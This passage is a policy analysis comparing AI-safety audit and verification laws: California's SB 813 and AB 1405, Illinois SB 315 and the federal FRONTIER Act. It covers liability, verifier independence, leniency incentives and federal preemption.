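Under the March 2025 version, a certificate gave a developer a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except where the harm was intentional. The Judiciary Committee's staff gave the example of a company that buys a certified AI application for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family could not successfully sue the company or the developer for negligence.

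The staff also feared that companies would avoid looking for dangers in a certified product, because knowing about them might make any resulting harm look intentional. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group, argued that the defence was unnecessary. Courts could already consider whether a company had followed good industry standards, so a developer certified by a strict MRO would have a strong argument without the defence, which would help most when the MRO's standards were poor.

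Senator McNerney agreed to weaken the protection, and later versions weakened it further.

| Version | Who checks | Effect of the check in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | MROs designated by the attorney general | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | MROs, with stricter rules on conflicts of interest | Court presumes the developer took due care unless there is contrary evidence |
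| July 2026 | Auditors and IVOs applying a state commission's standards | Audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |
| September 2026, signed | IVOs designated by a state agency | Same as in July |

Under the May 2025 version, the pedestrian's family could have sued the car company as usual, because the presumption protected only the developer. They could also have sued the developer if they had evidence of carelessness. Under the signed law, an audit is one more piece of evidence that either side can use. A favourable audit would help the developer, and a report that listed the fault before the accident would help the family.

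According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), a Senate committee held the bill back in May 2025, and McNerney revived it with amendments the following January. The Assembly passed it 67 to 6 on 30 August 2026, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

### What California enacted

The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors gain and lose IVO status. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and are free from control by the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies reasonable market rates, but its fee cannot depend on the result. Grounds for removal include misleading reports, poor records, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

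Stakeholders now have an advisory role. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the Legislature. It must also consult outsiders "as appropriate", and may choose consumer, labour and civil society groups, among others. The agency makes the decisions, so this is consultation in the sense of the Tunis summit.

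The law does not require any company to hire an IVO, so it sets no penalties for developers and gives IVOs no right to see anything a client wants to keep private. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, governance and funding. It does not have to report what it found at any company, so a developer could fail an assessment without the public hearing about it.

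Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. CIO Dive reports that it creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The 2025 version of the bill was meant for auditors who carry out audits required by state law, and would also have given companies a central place to find an auditor.

The Assembly committee's staff noted in July that California had never enacted an independent audit requirement for AI, despite many attempts. Legislators removed such a requirement from SB 53, the 2025 law that makes large developers publish their safety plans, and others from bills on chatbots and healthcare. Industry groups had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no agreed standards for the audits or the people doing them.

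SB 813 and AB 1405 partly address that objection by creating a way to recognise auditors before anyone has to hire them. But few auditors may apply, because developers can legally hire unlisted firms, and the main advantage of hiring an IVO is a credential that may impress customers or a court. California will probably need to require some audits before it can learn whether its new system works.

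### Illinois and a developer with $600 million in revenue

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026, and by September the office of US Representative Lori Trahan counted Illinois among the states with frontier safety laws, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The law covers developers that have more than $500 million in annual gross revenue and make large foundation models. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and, from 2028, hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

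Suppose a developer that earns $600 million a year trains such a model. The developer is over the threshold, so it has to publish a plan, in which it promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons before release and to get a senior manager's approval before its own engineers use a model. During the year it releases four models, and it skips the biological test for one of them to meet a launch date.

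The developer picks the auditor. The auditor is entitled to all materials it reasonably needs, so it can ask for the test records of all four models instead of accepting only the three good ones. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe the missed test, and give the developer's reason for it. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the manager responsible for the plan had enough authority to stop the launch. The lead auditor signs the report, which lists everyone who worked on it, explains the methods, and discloses any conflicts of interest.

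The state's attorney general and its emergency management agency can read the audit report. The developer must publish only a high-level summary, which might describe the missed test only as "one deviation from our procedures". It would be better for the auditor to write the summary, or at least confirm that it is fair, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

If the plan had promised biological testing only "where appropriate", the developer could argue that the fourth model did not need a test, and the auditor might find full compliance even though the model would be just as dangerous. But Illinois lists subjects a plan must cover, including cybersecurity and the internal use of models, so a developer cannot leave those out entirely.

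New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not appear to require an independent audit. The California committee's staff discussed only Illinois when they reviewed audit laws in other states. TechNet, a trade association that opposed SB 813, mentioned a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut.

### The federal FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest developers would need two kinds of outside check, and a middle group would need one.

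| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who may check | A third party that follows accepted auditing standards | A third party with proven competence | A federally licensed IVO, as well as the third-party auditor |
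| Conflicts of interest | Auditor must disclose them | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other; fee cannot depend on the result | IVO must be independent of the AI industry, under rules still to be written |
| Question | Did the developer comply? | Did the developer follow its own plan? | Is the plan good enough? |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Published | Summary | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report; officials can challenge redactions |

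The most important difference is that an IVO would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Catastrophic risk here means roughly the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer could not pass simply by promising little. But nobody knows how to measure the benefits or the risks well. Two competent IVOs could see the same evidence and disagree about whether faster medical research outweighs a small chance of a pandemic.

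The IVO would send its report to the developer and to an under secretary at the Department of Commerce at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain what it would fix, and the IVO would then have a week to say whether that was enough. By day 30 the developer would have to send the IVO's opinion to the under secretary and publish the redacted report. If federal or state officials thought the developer had removed too much, the under secretary could read the original and rule on the redactions. No evaluation contract at OpenAI or Anthropic is known to give an outsider that power.

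A very large developer that refused to give its IVO access could owe up to $1 million a day. However, the bill places no general duty on developers to make the repairs an IVO recommends. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Violating such an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. If a developer gave access and its model posed no such risk, the government could do little more than order another assessment. Fathom, which supports the bill, wants it to let the government make companies close known gaps earlier.

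Existing very large developers would have up to a year to hire an IVO, starting from the day the government first licensed one with room for a client. The duty would never begin if no organisation qualified.

### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. SB 813 might survive because it imposes no duties on developers.

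The Illinois developer in the example could end up with less oversight. If it earned $600 million in each of three years, its total revenue of $1.8 billion would easily pass the federal test for a large developer. But if it spent $900 million on AI in those years, it would fall below the spending threshold and need no federal audit, and Illinois could probably no longer require one. If it spent $1.2 billion, it would need a yearly audit but not an IVO.

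TechNet argues for a single national standard because companies might otherwise face contradictory state rules. That is a fair concern about technical standards, but one state can easily reuse another's audit of whether a company followed its own plan. SB 813 already tells the agency to accept similar audits where practicable. Congress could solve most of the problem by requiring states to accept a federal audit, while letting them audit companies the federal law does not cover.

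The bill was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said Congress could combine the bill with eleven related bills for a floor vote in December.

### Would verifiers compete by being lenient?

The Judiciary Committee's staff warned in 2025 that multistakeholder regulatory organizations competing for clients would lower their standards. The signed California law and the federal bill both let developers choose their verifiers, so verifiers still have this incentive, as Enron's auditor did.

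Supporters reply that the state can revoke a bad verifier's licence, but that threat works only if the verifier needs the licence. In California, an organisation that lost its IVO status could keep assessing AI companies. The threat is much stronger under the FRONTIER Act, because the organisation would lose access to the largest clients in the market.

The government would also struggle to identify a bad verifier by waiting for a disaster. Suppose lenient checks double a developer's yearly risk of a catastrophe from 1% to 2%. Over five years, a lenient verifier with one client would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record, compared with 95% for a strict one, so the government would learn almost nothing from those records.

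The FRONTIER Act takes a better approach by letting the under secretary order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier one. Doing this at random, say for one assessment in ten, would probably expose a lenient verifier within a few years. The bill does not require such checks. The proposed auditor of auditors would do much the same job.

The bill may also push verifiers towards excessive caution. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be insufficiently safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate repair. The easiest way for an IVO to protect itself is to recommend many repairs. Developers would then have to work out which ones mattered, and could miss an important warning.

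Having the government assign verifiers to companies, as the researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat, would deal with leniency more directly. A regulatory market is meant to make verifiers compete on quality, and assigning them would reduce that competition. The loss would be small, though, because developers are unlikely to compete for the verifier that finds the most faults.

### Protecting the verifier instead of the developer

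California dropped its legal shield for developers, but the FRONTIER Act contains one for IVOs. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for a death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, so owners of damaged property could not sue. The plaintiff would need clear and convincing evidence, and an IVO that had followed the government's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

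One practical argument for limiting evaluators' liability is that a single catastrophe could produce claims far larger than any evaluator's assets, and few organisations would take the work if one mistake could ruin them. Companies harmed by an AI model could still sue its developer, which has more money and more control over the risk.

Even so, the shield is too broad. It covers careless work as well as honest error. The bill also prohibits an IVO from knowingly misleading the government but sets no fine for doing so. Revocation would be almost the only punishment, and a verifier that planned to leave the business could ignore it. Allowing capped damages for gross negligence would keep the risk affordable and still give IVOs a financial reason to be careful.

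### Who wanted these laws

Fathom, the main promoter of the certification market, told the Judiciary Committee in 2025 that only a handful of organisations were likely to qualify as MROs and that it was one of them. *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety*, from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank generally favourable to the bill, urged caution about deciding too early who should do the certifying.

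OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill. Their support could mean the companies expect audits to be easy to pass, or can afford them more easily than smaller competitors can. But Anthropic has also asked for stricter rules than Illinois adopted. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing and for the power to block unsafe models. The company's accompanying proposal would let the evaluator publish its own review, including criticism of the developer's conduct, whereas in Illinois the developer publishes the summary.

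Industry was also divided. TechNet opposed SB 813 and the Chamber of Commerce demanded changes, while several AI safety groups supported it. The sponsor, Fathom, originally proposed certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits. That exchange was dropped, which is decent evidence that Fathom did not control the outcome. The signed law places no duty on developers, which is more consistent with industry influence, though legislators may instead have doubted that there were enough auditors.

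Private verifiers are attractive for their expertise, but that expertise brings some risk of capture. A government agency would have to recruit from the same small field. Disclosing funding helps, and both SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act require it. The FRONTIER Act would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report annually on how independent the IVOs are.

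Speed is a better argument for having IVOs update tests than for creating the IVO system. An IVO could add a test for a new danger within weeks, while a legislature might take years. But in California, the deadline for the first criteria falls almost three years after SB 813 was introduced. A state that wants outside checks sooner can follow Illinois and require audits from existing competent auditors, then add licences once it has seen their work.
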